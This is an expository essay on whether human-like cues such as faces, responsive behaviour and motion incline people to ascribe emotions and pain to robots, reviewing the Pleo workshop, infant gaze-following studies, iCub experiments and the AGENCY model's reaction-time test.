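# Do human-like cues make people ascribe emotions and pain to robots?

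## The question and the terms it needs

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of humanlike characteristics to things that are not human. To ascribe a mental state to something is to credit it with that state, whether in words, in behaviour or in an unspoken inclination. People who meet a robot may talk to it, comfort it or describe it as sad, yet when researchers ask them outright whether a robot feels pain, they usually say no. Some philosophers and psychologists explain this mismatch by proposing that simple cues, such as eyes or responses to a person's behaviour, automatically incline people to credit a machine with feelings, and that reflection then overrides the inclination. The dispute is about what people ascribe to robots, which is a separate question from whether any robot feels anything.

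Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, saw the mismatch at a workshop that she and Hannes Gassert ran at a conference in Geneva. As Darling recounts in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), they divided about 30 adults into five groups and gave each group a Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur with big eyes and rubbery skin. Pleo's sensors let it react to touch and to its position in space, so that anyone who lifts it by the tail makes it squirm and whimper. The groups named their robots, dressed them up and played with them for some 45 minutes. Then the organisers told them to hit the robots, and nobody would do it with any force. One woman agreed to take a hammer to another group's Pleo in order to save her own group's. She stopped mid-swing, leaned down to pet the dinosaur, stood up to try again and found that she couldn't. In the discussion afterwards everyone agreed that the robot was an unfeeling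 machine. (Darling reports this of the whole group and does not quote the woman separately.)

Darling says the workshop "wasn't science". It had no comparison group, the organisers egged people on in front of an audience, and one man eventually destroyed a Pleo with a hatchet, after a threat to destroy them all. Nor does everyone treat the toy tenderly. IEEE Spectrum's *Pleo the Poopfree Pet* reports that the reviewer's children most enjoyed holding it upside down by the tail, making it scream and seeing how quickly they could calm it. The workshop is still useful for sorting out terms, because several different things were happening at once.

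### Four things that are easily run together

Recognising what emotion a robot displays is the least demanding of them. Anyone who hears Pleo whimper can tell that the sound stands for distress, just as they can tell that a cartoon face is sad, without deciding whether the robot feels anything. Darling calls Pleo's whimpering "feigned distress".

Feeling sorry for a robot is an emotion in the observer. Darling felt "gut-wrenching empathy" when a friend dangled her Pleo by its tail, and she began to pet and soothe the toy, although she knew exactly what it was programmed to do. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), a study of reactions to videos of people abusing robots, uses the term "irrational empathy" for viewers' sympathy towards a spider-like robot that they otherwise assessed as a machine. A person may refuse to smash a robot with a hammer out of such sympathy, or because it seems nasty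 to destroy something other people have grown fond of, without thinking that the robot would suffer.

Being inclined to ascribe a feeling to a robot goes further than sympathizing with it, because it means being inclined to think that the robot is in a particular state, such as pain or fear. On reflection, a person may suppress this inclination before it shows in anything they say. One participant in Geneva took the batteries out of her group's Pleo and explained, somewhat sheepishly, that she was trying to spare it the pain. Taken literally, her remark goes beyond sympathy because it attributes pain to the robot, but she may have been joking.

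The last of the four is judging that the robot has the feeling. A considered judgement is the answer a person gives after a chance to reflect, and in Geneva everyone's answer was no.

Researchers commonly hold that people can attribute a mental state to a robot without believing that the state is real. They usually cite an old experiment by Heider and Simmel, in which viewers spoke of small moving geometrical shapes as if they had beliefs and desires. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, disputes this view, arguing that on a plausible reading of "attribute", a person who attributes a state is already committed to its reality. On that reading, it is nearly contradictory to say that the woman with the hammer attributed pain to the dinosaur but did not believe that it was in pain. The notion of an inclination avoids this difficulty, because a disposition to believe something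 does not commit a person to its truth if reflection stops it from becoming a belief.

Datteri also describes stances between plain belief and plain disbelief. A person may have no view, may take talk of a robot's pain to refer to something non-mental, or may treat the pain as real within a story. The last stance, which he calls fictionalism, is a serious alternative to belief as an explanation of how people respond. Darling describes a "collective willingness to suspend disbelief" in the room. The people there had spent most of an hour naming and dressing toy dinosaurs, and they may have been playing along.

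### Low road and high road

The two-process explanation draws on dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that divide thinking into intuitive and reflective kinds. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Justin Sytsma describes the version that his colleagues Brian Fiala, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols defend for ascription to robots. The intuitive process, called the low road, is fast and automatic, and uses simple cues to sort things into agents and non-agents. The reflective process, called the high road, is slow and deliberate, and draws on a person's general beliefs, such as the belief that machines cannot feel. An agent cue is a feature that supposedly triggers the low road. These cues, all of which Pleo has, are eyes or a face, distinctive motion, and contingent interaction, which is behaviour whose timing and content depend on what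 the other party has just done.

In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013), two psychologists who did much to develop the theory, define reflective processing (Type 2) by its need for working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. Reflective processing lets people reason about suppositions that they keep apart from their beliefs. Intuitive processing (Type 1) runs by itself and does not require working memory. Type 1 is typically fast and Type 2 slow, but speed does not define either, and Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer that an answer is intuitive because it is quick. This matters for robots because some of the evidence consists of reaction times, and a person can apply a familiar rule, such as "machines don't feel", very quickly.

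Theorists disagree about how the two kinds of processing combine. Evans and Stanovich favour a default-interventionist structure, in which the intuitive process supplies an answer that stands unless reflection corrects it. In the parallel-competitive alternative, which they credit to Steven Sloman among others, both processes run from the start and each produces its own answer, so the person has to resolve any conflict. Most writing on robots assumes the default-interventionist form. In *Model of Dual Anthropomorphism*, for example, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2018) suggest that a fast process classifies an object as humanlike and that a reflective process may then moderate the classification.

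The two structures lead to somewhat different expectations. If the intuitive answer stands by default, people who lack the time, motive or attention to reflect should tend to say that the robot is in pain. If the processes compete, people start forming the denial from the beginning, and they may still feel inclined to think the robot is in pain after sincerely saying that it isn't. The hammer case looks at first more like competition, since the woman presumably knew all along that Pleo was a toy. A defender of the default-interventionist structure can answer that she could have known this without taking it into account as she swung the hammer.

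It is also possible that a single kind of reasoning produces both quick and careful judgements, as critics of dual-process theory hold. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their default-interventionist model resembles the single-process model they set out to oppose. On a single-process view, people would weigh a robot's whimper, its eyes and their knowledge of machines together, and their judgements would vary with how much weight the situation gives each.

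### How researchers study ascription

A direct measure asks people what they think of the robot, in a questionnaire, a rating scale or an interview. Most research relies on such measures, but Galvez and Hanono (2024) reviewed self-report instruments for humanoid robots and found no standard one. Koban and Banks distinguish two kinds of direct measure. In mind perception, people rate a robot's particular mental capacities, and in mind ascription, they say explicitly whether it has a mind. A direct measure can name the state at issue, but it also invites reflection. If people are inclined to ascribe that state to a robot but reflection blocks the inclination, a questionnaire is likely to miss it.

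An indirect measure infers ascription from how fast people respond, what they do, or how their brains and bodies react. It may detect an inclination that people never put into words, but it is often unclear exactly what it has detected. For example, *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people respond when a robot shuts down, notes that earlier researchers had treated the time people take to switch off a robot as an indicator of how animate it seems to them, and also of their empathy for it. Seeing a robot as animate is different from empathizing with it, and neither amounts to ascribing pain to it.

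The two sorts of measure reach different states, so they can disagree without either being faulty. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) uses this possibility to reconcile two sets of findings, arguing that implicit attribution is automatic and explicit attribution is deliberate. The reasoning is reasonable but needs independent support, because if every disagreement between a questionnaire and a behavioural test counted as a sign of two processes, no result could be evidence against the theory. Datteri cautions about both sorts of measure that no particular utterance or movement is enough to make it true that someone has attributed a mental state.

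Studies also differ in what they show participants. Some use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a case followed by questions about it. Sytsma gives a typical example. Jimmy is a relatively simple robot with a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In a room with one blue, one red and one green box, Jimmy follows an instruction to put the blue box in front of the door, and does so again on three consecutive days with the boxes in a new order. Other participants read the same story about Timmy, a normal undergraduate. The researcher then asks whether Jimmy or Timmy saw blue. Vignettes are cheap, and they let a researcher change one detail while keeping the rest the same. But participants read a description of a cue, usually with at most a picture, instead of encountering the cue itself, and they have time to think.

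A live study puts the participant in the same room as a physical robot. A video shows real movement, but the robot on the screen cannot react to the viewer.

Many robots cannot yet do what a live study requires, so researchers often use the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) describes a set-up with two "wizards", one for the dialogue and one for the robot's navigation, because a single operator had struggled to do both. The method works only if participants do not realise that a person is controlling the robot. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) sharply criticises how robot researchers now use the method. Developers were originally meant to replace the wizard gradually with code. The paper argues that this aim has largely disappeared from work with robots, and that researchers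 can role-play any scenario they like because a human operator can cover for abilities that may be impossible to build.

The complaint has less force against research on ascription than against research on whether robots are useful. Ascription depends on what participants think they are dealing with, and to a deceived participant the robot looks like a responsive machine. The complaint still limits the conclusions, because a person produces the robot's responses in such a study, and a strong reaction to them may not carry over to robots that run on their own software.

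### Why pain and emotion are the hard cases

People attribute some mental states to robots more readily than others. Psychologists often distinguish agency (capacities such as planning and deciding) from experience (emotion and sensation). *Mind in the Machine* (2018) summarises a common view in that literature, that many people allow robots some agency but regard them as less capable of emotions and sensations. Fiala, Arico and Nichols, in a passage that Sytsma quotes, call it "effectively a platitude in our culture" that robots are incapable of pain or emotion; there is no such platitude about seeing or deciding.

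Part of the reason may be that we can tell from a robot's performance whether it sees, in an ordinary sense of the word. Jimmy fetches the blue box every time, so it is natural to say that Jimmy "saw the blue box". No task gives us a similar way to tell that a robot is in pain. *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011), an essay from the National Humanities Center, describes a hypothetical robot that has excellent detectors but no sensations, and can do everything that C3PO does in *Star Wars*. When such a robot announces that Luke is in terrible pain, we may doubt that it understands the word "pain", since it has never felt any.

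Sytsma discusses two more specific explanations. On the valence account, which he first proposed with Edouard Machery, people deny robots the mental states that feel good or bad to the subject. He later doubted this and proposed a "naive" account. He suggests that ordinary people think of both colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this account, people say the robot Jimmy sees red because the red is there on the box, but deny that he feels pain because they don't think there is any pain there for him to feel.

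Pain and emotion are also the easiest cases for testing the two-process explanation. If an agent cue inclines people to say that a robot sees, and their general beliefs allow it, the low road and the high road give the same answer, so nobody can tell which one produced it. The two should give different answers about pain.

### Three claims for the evidence to decide

The explanation amounts to three claims, and each could fail while the others held.

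One view is that human-like cues make people inclined to ascribe emotions and pain to robots. The best-known version is the AGENCY model, presented in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011), which holds that simple features such as eyes automatically dispose people to attribute conscious states to anything that has those features. To support this model, a study has to show that people ascribe such states to the robot, rather than only feeling sympathy or recognizing what its face displays, and that they do so without deliberation.

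Another possibility is that people are inclined to ascribe pain to robots, but reflection blocks the inclination. People who say on a questionnaire that a robot feels no pain may have overcome an impulse to say otherwise, or may never have had one. To distinguish these cases, experimenters can compare people who reflect freely with people whose reflection is hindered. If hindering reflection does not increase ascriptions of pain, there was probably little inclination to block.

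The remaining claim is that real robots trigger the inclination more strongly than descriptions do. *You, Robot* (2014), a chapter by Fiala, Arico and Nichols, draws on research with Roomba vacuum cleaners and humanoid robots on the ground that these are closer to real life than a paragraph of text. This is plausible and would explain why people who meet a Pleo behave so differently from people who read about Jimmy. But live studies tend to record people's behavior, while vignette studies record their answers, so the difference may come from the measure rather than the robot's presence. A fair comparison would ask the same question of people who read about a robot, people who watch it on video and people who stand next to it.

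## Which cues make a machine seem to have a mind: responsive behaviour, faces and motion

If human-like cues incline people to ascribe feelings to robots, some of those cues should also make a thing seem to have simpler mental states, such as seeing or wanting. Much of the evidence comes from infants, who have presumably not yet learned the belief that machines cannot feel. *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions* (Kominsky, 2022) lists many surface features that very young infants use to identify animate agents: eyes, faces, body covering, body parts, animal-like locomotion and self-generated motion. The AGENCY model has a shorter list: faces, distinctive motion and contingent interaction. The model also claims that these cues incline people to ascribe pain, which needs separate evidence because most experiments on the cues concern attention and goals.

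### Putting a number on responsiveness

The timing of a contingent interaction is easier to measure than its content. Contingency is the chance of a response after one's action minus the chance of that response without the action:

contingency = P(response | action) − P(response | no action)

Suppose a visitor waves at a robot 20 times, and the robot beeps within a second of 18 of the waves. It also beeps in 2 of 20 one-second stretches when the visitor keeps still. The contingency is the difference between these two rates, 18/20 − 2/20, or 0.8. If another robot beeps on a timer, in 18 of the 20 stretches with a wave and 18 of the 20 without, it beeps after waves just as often, but its contingency is zero. A toy that whimpers most of the time but goes quiet when its owner strokes it is obviously responsive, yet its contingency for whimpering is negative.

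High contingency does not by itself identify an agent. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) point out that a mirror reflection and the sound of a piano one is playing both depend closely on one's own actions. They also cite the psychologist John Watson's suggestion that infants from about four months prefer contingency that is high but imperfect. Such a preference would direct them towards other people, who, unlike the infants' own limbs, do not respond to them perfectly.

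Whether a responsive thing seems to be an agent may also depend on what its responses consist of. Tauzin and Gergely (2021), in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, showed infants animations of two unfamiliar entities taking turns to produce short sequences of sounds. In one condition, each entity repeated the other's sequence exactly. In another, the reply kept part of the sequence and changed the rest, and in a third, the replies were random. One of the entities then turned towards one of two objects. Infants looked longer at that object only after the partly predictable exchanges, although the entities took turns in all three conditions. Tauzin and Gergely conclude that infants in this condition ascribed agency to the entity and understood its movement as directed at the object. The experiment did not measure whether infants ascribed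 emotion or pain.

### An object that answers an infant

Watson had shown much earlier that two-month-olds respond socially to an object whose movement depends on their own. As Tauzin and Gergely describe his experiment, infants could set off a toy above their crib by moving their heads. Once they discovered this, they moved their heads more and began to smile and coo at the toy. Infants whose toy moved independently of them did not. Smiling at a toy is a social response, but it does not show what state, if any, the infant ascribes to the toy.

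Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998), in *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, tested a more specific response, gaze following. They built a dog-sized object covered in brown fake fur, with a beeper and a light hidden inside. It was shaped roughly like a four-legged animal, without distinct body parts. One version had eyes, a nose and ears, and the other had only a hole for the light to shine through.

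Each 12-month-old sat opposite the object for a minute. For some infants, it beeped when they made a sound and flashed when they moved. The experimenters matched each infant in a yoked control group to one of these infants. The control infant experienced the same amount and rate of beeping and flashing, but nothing the infant did affected it. The object then turned 45 degrees to one side, and the researchers counted the infant's looks in that direction and in the opposite one. Another group faced a responsive adult stranger instead of the object.

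When the researchers compared the two conditions, they found that the object reacted within a second to 90% of the infants' behaviours in the responsive condition and 14% in the yoked condition. Contingency also depends on how often the object reacted without a preceding behaviour, which these figures don't measure. The yoked object acted independently of the infant, so a reaction should have been about as likely without a preceding behaviour as with one, which puts its contingency near zero. The responsive object acted mainly in reply, so its contingency cannot have been far below 0.9.

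Infants followed an object's turn if it had a face or had responded to them, but not if it had neither cue. They followed an object with both cues no more than an object with only one, and about as much as they followed a stranger.

Adults divide the same objects in much the same way. In *The Attribution of Intentionality to Novel Objects* (1997), Johnson showed each of 53 undergraduates one version and asked them to describe and explain what they had seen. Adults were unlikely to talk to a furry object, so a confederate talked to it instead. Johnson counted the people who used mental terms, such as writing that the object was "looking around" or "wanted to talk".

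| Object | Infants: looks in the object's direction minus looks the other way (mean) | Adults using mental terms |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive, with a face | 1.54 | 67% of 12 |
| Responsive, no face | 1.35 | 77% of 13 |
| Unresponsive, with a face | 1.18 | 83% of 12 |
| Unresponsive, no face | −0.46 | 6% of 16 |

The top three adult figures differ by only two or three people, so those differences mean little, but the drop to one person in 16 is more meaningful. Johnson takes the match between infants and adults to suggest that the same mechanisms underlie both responses.

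It is less clear what the infants were ascribing to the object. The most obvious possibility is attention, meaning that they looked where the object turned because they took it to be looking at something. Two older explanations of why infants follow a turning head don't require them to ascribe a mind. Either the movement of a head or eyes is a signal that directs the infant's own gaze, or infants have learned that interesting things tend to happen where their caretakers turn. Johnson and colleagues argue that simple versions of both fail, because infants did not follow the faceless, unresponsive object, even though it had the same fur, outline and turning movement as the objects they did follow. They accept that the result does not settle the question. An infant might have a category of things that respond, and follow those things, without ascribing attention to them.

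The comparison also has a small flaw. Before the minute began, an assistant greeted the object. In the responsive conditions it turned to the assistant, beeped and flashed in reply, while in the yoked conditions it stayed still and silent. So the infants in the yoked conditions had also just seen the object fail to respond to a person.

A different method tests whether infants ascribe goals to an object. The object repeatedly approaches one of two targets until the infant loses interest, and the experimenter then swaps the targets' positions. If the infant took the original target to be the object's goal, the infant should look longer when the object approaches the other one, even though the path is familiar. Shimizu and Johnson (2004) applied this method to an unfamiliar faceless object. According to Beier and Carey, infants who had watched such an object beep in reply to an experimenter's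 speech later treated its movement as directed at a goal. Johnson, Shimizu and Ok (2007), in *Actors and actions*, followed this up by asking which actions of an unfamiliar agent 12-month-olds take to have goals. An experimenter's friendly talk was not enough if the object did not answer. An infant could ascribe a goal to an object without supposing that it feels anything.

### Watching a robot respond to somebody else

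People often meet robots as bystanders, and infants seem to learn about a machine by watching it interact with others. In *"Social" robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) used a metallic humanoid robot 50 cm tall, with two black camera rims where a person has eyes. Sixty-four 18-month-old infants, in four groups of 16, watched the robot for under two minutes. It never responded to them.

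The social group saw the robot and an experimenter play together. The robot touched its torso when she asked where its tummy was, copied her arm movements, and then made movements for her to copy. An operator in the next room triggered each movement, a method known as Wizard of Oz. Adults in a pilot study who did not know about the operator thought the robot had sensors for sound and sight. For the second group, a computer replayed the same robot movements while the experimenter sat still. The third group also saw these robot movements, but the experimenter went through her part in reverse order, so her actions no longer matched the robot's. The last group saw her perform her part to a motionless robot.

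The experimenter then left, and the robot turned its head four times, each time towards one of two objects. In the social group, 13 of the 16 infants looked at least once at the object the robot was facing, compared with 7 in the group with the still experimenter, 9 in the mismatched group and 3 in the group with the motionless robot. Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that infants treated the responsive robot as something that can see. Their measure is stricter than Johnson and her colleagues' because infants had to look at the object itself, not just towards the correct side.

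The result is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Following the robot once in four trials counted as a success, and the social group's mean score was only 0.56 on a scale from −4 to 4. The published tests compare all four groups at once, or each group with chance. None directly compares the social group with the mismatched group, although that comparison matters most for contingency. The difference between those two groups is four infants.

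Meltzoff and colleagues also suggest that imitation is an especially strong cue, since a robot could hardly copy someone at a distance without seeing them. This fits poorly with Tauzin and Gergely's finding that exact repetition had no effect, but two differences between the studies may explain the conflict. The robot in Meltzoff's study also nodded in answer to questions and led some of the games, so its behaviour was only partly predictable from the experimenter's. The infants in that study were eight months older than Tauzin and Gergely's.

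Beier and Carey asked whether an observed exchange has to look social or whether contingency is enough. Infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an experimenter with a furry, faceless object that beeped and flashed in a fixed pattern. Between the beeps, he talked and smiled at the object, clapped his hands at it playfully, or knocked two sticks together with a neutral face. The timing was the same in all three conditions. Infants followed the object's turn after the conversation and, less reliably, after the hand clapping. They did not follow it after the stick knocking, whether the experimenter had looked at his own hands or stared at the object throughout.

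Beier and Carey then ran a similar experiment with 89 adults. They replaced the fur with bright green modelling material so that nothing about the object looked like an animal. They asked participants why "the thing on the stage" had turned and what had happened after the experimenter left. They counted participants as ascribers if they used plainly mental terms, such as looking or wanting.

| What the adults saw | Adults using mental terms |
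|---|---|
| Experimenter talks, object replies | 11 of 19 |
| Experimenter talks, object stays silent | 6 of 20 |
| Experimenter stays silent, object beeps | 3 of 16 |
| Experimenter knocks sticks together, object replies | 2 of 17 |
| A second unfamiliar object flashes, object replies | 2 of 17 |

Adults ascribed more to the object when it replied within something recognisable as a conversation. Those who saw contingency without a social setting ascribed no more to it than those who saw no contingency, and a social setting without contingency also had little effect. Participants ascribed attention, desires and communication to the object, and one described it as flirting. The researchers did not ask about pain, and the object did nothing to suggest it.

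These adults knew the object was mechanical. They may have described it in mental terms because they guessed that the experimenter wanted them to. Beier and Carey reply that he treated the object as a partner just as much when it stayed silent, yet significantly fewer people then described it that way. The researchers think it at least possible that an automatic mechanism represents the object as an agent and makes mental words come more naturally, whatever the speaker believes.

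They also consider an explanation close to the two-process one, that contingency always triggers an ascription, which people then withdraw when the scene looks wrong. They reply that people had no reason to withdraw an ascription when the object interacted with a second unfamiliar object, because nobody has expectations about how two such objects normally interact. That argument seems good against a correction based on what social exchanges usually look like, but weaker against one based on the knowledge that both objects are machines. However, the people who watched the conversation also knew that the object was a machine, and more than half of them still used mental terms.

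Beier and Carey limit their conclusion to exchanges that people observe. When the infant is the partner, a wide range of actions seems to work, including kicks, sounds and eye movements, and these need not resemble a conversation. A person who plays with a robot may therefore be influenced just by the robot reacting to what they do, in a way that a bystander would not. None of these experiments tested that with adults.

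### Motion

The classic demonstration for motion is a short animated film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. Two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, that chased, fought and hid from each other. The viewers ascribed goals and intentions to the shapes, and some also ascribed emotion, describing a triangle as angry.

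The film shows that a shape needs neither a face nor a body to be described this way. It does not separate the effect of motion from that of responsive behaviour, because the shapes also react to one another, with one retreating as another advances. A viewer who tells a story about an angry triangle also may not be inclined to think that it felt anger, because asking someone what happened in a film is close to asking them to tell a story.

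Babies only a couple of days old turn towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed, according to *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023), a review of how people ascribe animacy and mental states to moving shapes. This does not show that newborns ascribe anything to the shapes. *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* reports that infants ascribe goals to a nonhuman agent at five months. The study tested whether infants learn about goals from people and extend the idea to other things, or whether features such as self-propulsion activate a specialised system from the start. The finding favours the second view.

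Self-propelled motion is not always enough to make an object seem to have a mind. The faceless, unresponsive object in the 1998 experiment beeped, flashed and turned without anyone visibly touching it, and infants ignored where it pointed. Beier and Carey found the same in their own version of the experiment. Earlier experiments that they cite suggest that the movement must also seem directed at a goal. Twelve-month-olds treated geometric figures as agents when the figures kept reaching the same end point by different paths, or took an efficient route given the obstacles. The results may also differ because the tests do, since an infant can take a box to be heading somewhere without taking it to be looking at anything.

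This makes "distinctive motion" a rather difficult cue for robots to provide. A robot that rolls about under its own power shows less of it than one that steers around a chair to reach its charger.

### Faces

A face seems the simplest cue to add to a machine. In the furry-object experiments, a face was enough even when the object did not respond to the infant, and 10 of 12 adults described that version in mental terms.

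Meltzoff's robot complicates this. It had a head and two dark circles for eyes in every group, yet only 3 of the 16 infants who had seen it stand motionless while the experimenter spoke to it followed its gaze. Meltzoff and colleagues infer that a humanoid appearance was not sufficient. Infants may find camera rims on a metal box less face-like than felt eyes with a nose and ears. Or they may have taken the robot's failure to respond as evidence that it couldn't see. Meltzoff and colleagues favour an account like this, in which infants collect evidence both that a thing can see and that it can't. The furry object had also failed to respond to its visitor, but it then beeped and flashed for a minute.

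In 2013, Broadbent and colleagues had a healthcare robot take the blood pressure of 30 adults three times each. The robot's screen showed a humanlike face, a silver face or no face, in random order. Participants rated the robot as having the most mind, and as the most alive and sociable, when it showed the humanlike face. They found the silver face the eeriest.

The robot did the same job each time, so the difference in ratings is good evidence that the face itself changed them. But each participant saw all three versions and could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing. "Mind" is also a broad thing to rate. Someone may give a robot a higher score because it seems cleverer or more attentive, so an overall difference in mind is not evidence that a face makes people ascribe pain. Finally, the ratings are direct measures, so they don't show whether the face produced a fast inclination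 or a considered opinion about what sort of machine would have such a face.

### Adults with humanoid robots

The best-known experiments on a responsive humanoid robot use iCub, a child-sized robot with a face and moving eyes. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues reported three of them in *Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (2021), a preprint of work they published in 2022. With 119 participants in total, they tested whether people interpret iCub's behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* (2022) describes the procedure.

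Before and after meeting the robot iCub, participants looked at pictures of it in various situations and chose between a mechanical and an intentional explanation of its behaviour. For example, they chose whether iCub picked up a tool because it "grasped the closest object" or because it "was fascinated by tool use". In the first two experiments, the researchers remotely controlled iCub so that it greeted people, introduced itself and asked their names. It kept eye contact, and during three short documentaries it made sounds and facial expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. In the third experiment, it made no eye contact, spoke only recorded sentences about its calibration, and responded to the films with a beep and repetitive movements.

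Participants who watched the films alongside the sociable iCub became more likely to choose intentional explanations, but those who met the machine-like iCub did not. The robot looked the same in both cases, so its body and face alone did not produce the change.

It is harder to say which part of iCub's behaviour had this effect. Eye contact, responses to the participant and emotional expression all changed together from one experiment to the next. The emotional expressions were reactions to the film, not to the participant. The preprint's title suggests another explanation, that people came to believe they were sharing an experience with the robot. The questionnaire concerns motives and intentions, not pain. Being fascinated by a tool comes close to an emotion, but preferring that answer to a mechanical one does not amount to ascribing sadness to iCub, even though iCub had just displayed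 it.

People may not need displays of emotion to make this shift. In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub increases the likelihood of adopting the intentional stance*, Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022) had participants track and detect targets together with iCub, in complementary roles. Afterwards, participants were more likely to see the robot as an intentional agent. Answering the questions a second time probably doesn't explain the change if the machine-like iCub produced no such shift. But a joint task involves a common goal as well as mutual responses, so the shift may not be due to responsiveness alone. The study also again measured whether people ascribed intentions to the robot, not feelings.

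Richer conversation can also make a robot seem responsive. In *You got the feeling*, De Marchi, Gena and Lieto (2024) had 32 students talk with two virtual robots. Both robots expressed joy, envy, sadness, surprise, disapproval and curiosity in text generated by ChatGPT. The researchers simplified the text for one robot, NAO, into short, neutral statements. The other, Pepper, asked for the student's name, remembered it, set the scene for each emotion and adapted the conversation to the student's answers. After each dialogue, the students reported which emotion they had perceived and how involved they had felt.

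This design cannot separate the effect of dialogue from that of appearance, because Pepper always had the richer conversation and NAO the simpler one. Pepper's dialogue was also both more responsive and more emotional, so the effects of those two features cannot be separated either. A more basic problem is that the students identified the emotion a robot expressed, and someone can recognise envy in a robot's lines without ascribing envy to the robot. De Marchi and colleagues nevertheless treat correct recognition as a sign that people can ascribe the right emotional states to a talking robot. Pain was not among the six emotions, so the students did not rate it.

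None of these experiments with adults and humanoid robots varies contingency alone while keeping appearance and expressed emotion fixed. For infants, the comparison between the two faceless versions of the furry object comes close, except that only one version responded when greeted. The nearest case with a real robot is Meltzoff's mismatched group, in which the robot and the experimenter both made their usual movements but those movements did not fit together. Beier and Carey's stick clapping provides the cleanest contrast among adults, and there contingency alone had no effect. All three comparisons concern whether a thing can see or has intentions. None included a question about whether it could be hurt, or a situation in which it might have been.

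## From cue to inclination: the AGENCY model and its reaction-time test

An infant who looks where a furry object turns treats it as able to see, which is much less than thinking that it can suffer. The AGENCY model, developed by Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Robert Goldberg and Shaun Nichols, traces both ascriptions to a single step, in which people class a thing as an agent.

### The steps of the model

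The process starts when a person detects an agent cue. The low road then classifies the thing as an agent, which disposes the person to ascribe mental states to it. None of these steps requires reasoning, though the high road may still stop the disposition before the person answers.

"Agent" is a technical term here. In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a master's thesis that builds on the model, Adleberg (2013) explains that people who class something as an agent credit it with desires and intentions and expect it to pursue goals. They need not think it can deliberate or tell right from wrong. Insects count as agents in this sense, but potted plants don't, although Adleberg suggests a plant might start to seem conscious if it scooted towards a watering can.

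Adleberg divides the model into two theses. According to the sufficiency thesis, classing a thing as an agent is enough to incline people to ascribe conscious states to it. According to the necessity thesis, people have no such inclination towards things they don't class as agents. The original wording is more cautious, since both claims begin with "typically", as quoted by Björnsson and Shepherd (2020) in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*. The necessity claim also covers only a "quick, automatic inclination", so people could still conclude by reasoning that something without any agent cues is conscious.

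### Why the model has no separate category for conscious states

Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. They usually contrast such states with others, such as intentions, that need not feel like anything. The low road does not use this contrast. Sytsma explains that anything it classes as an agent becomes a candidate for a wide range of mental states, conscious or not, and whether or not they feel good or bad. Someone who watches an ant turn towards a crumb should therefore be inclined to think that the ant wants the crumb, sees it and could be hurt.

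This is less odd than it may sound to a philosopher. Some researchers Reuter reviews in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* argue that ordinary people have no concept of consciousness at all. Sytsma holds that people don't follow the philosophers' distinction in their considered answers either, and sees the AGENCY model as a compatible claim about their quick inclinations.

A survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) seems to count against the model. As Adleberg recounts, people credited frogs and foetuses with a lot of experience but little agency, and credited robots and God with more agency than experience. If classing a thing as an agent inclines people to think that it feels, agency and experience should go together. Arico and colleagues reply that the survey measured a much richer kind of agency, including self-control, morality, planning and thought. A frog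 has little of that kind of agency but is clearly an agent in their minimal sense.

The reply works for frogs but not for robots, which may have all the agent cues and still get low ratings for experience. In the model, only the high road can explain those ratings.

### The speeded task

Arico and colleagues tested the model by giving participants two seconds to accept or reject each of 120 pairings of an entity with a property. The eight categories of entity were mammals, birds, insects, plants, vehicles, artifacts, natural objects that move and inanimate natural objects. There was no category for robots. The eight properties were "feels anger", "feels happy", "feels pain", "feels pride", "hunts", "is a living thing", "made of metal" and "is colored white".

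The researchers pooled anger, happiness and pain as simple conscious states, and compared insects with three kinds of thing that lack the agent cues. Adleberg gives the rates of "yes" answers, and Björnsson and Shepherd report which "no" answers were slow.

| Entity | "Yes" to anger, happiness or pain | Time taken to say "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Insects | 70% of trials | Slower |
| Plants | 10% | Slower |
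| Vehicles | 6% | Faster |
| Moving natural objects | 6% | Faster |

The model predicts the "yes" answers. Vehicles and some natural objects move, yet people hardly ever credited them with feelings, so the idea of movement alone was not enough to prompt a "yes".

Adleberg says this experiment presented entities such as insects and machines as words, while Björnsson and Shepherd say that participants saw pictures. If participants read the word "ant", they saw no eyes or motion and had to rely on what they already knew about ants. The task would then test whether people quickly ascribe feelings to kinds of things they remember as agents, but not the model's first step, in which a perceived cue triggers the classification. Pictures could show eyes, but still not contingent interaction.

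Insects are also an awkward test case for an inclination that reflection overrides. People don't generally take it for granted that insects can't feel pain, and many would say after careful thought that a wasp can. For those people the low road and the high road agree, so a "yes" could come from either. The two-second limit doesn't rule out the high road, because it leaves enough time to apply a familiar belief. Pooling the three states also makes the result harder to apply to pain, because people may have accepted "feels pain" for insects much more often than "feels happy".

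### From a slow "no" to a suppressed inclination

The response times are meant to reveal the inclination in people who said "no". Arico and colleagues reason that the cues bias a person towards seeing the insect as an agent and so towards ascribing feelings to it. Other processes oppose the ascription, and resolving the conflict takes time. A person who denies that a truck feels pain has no such conflict and can answer sooner.

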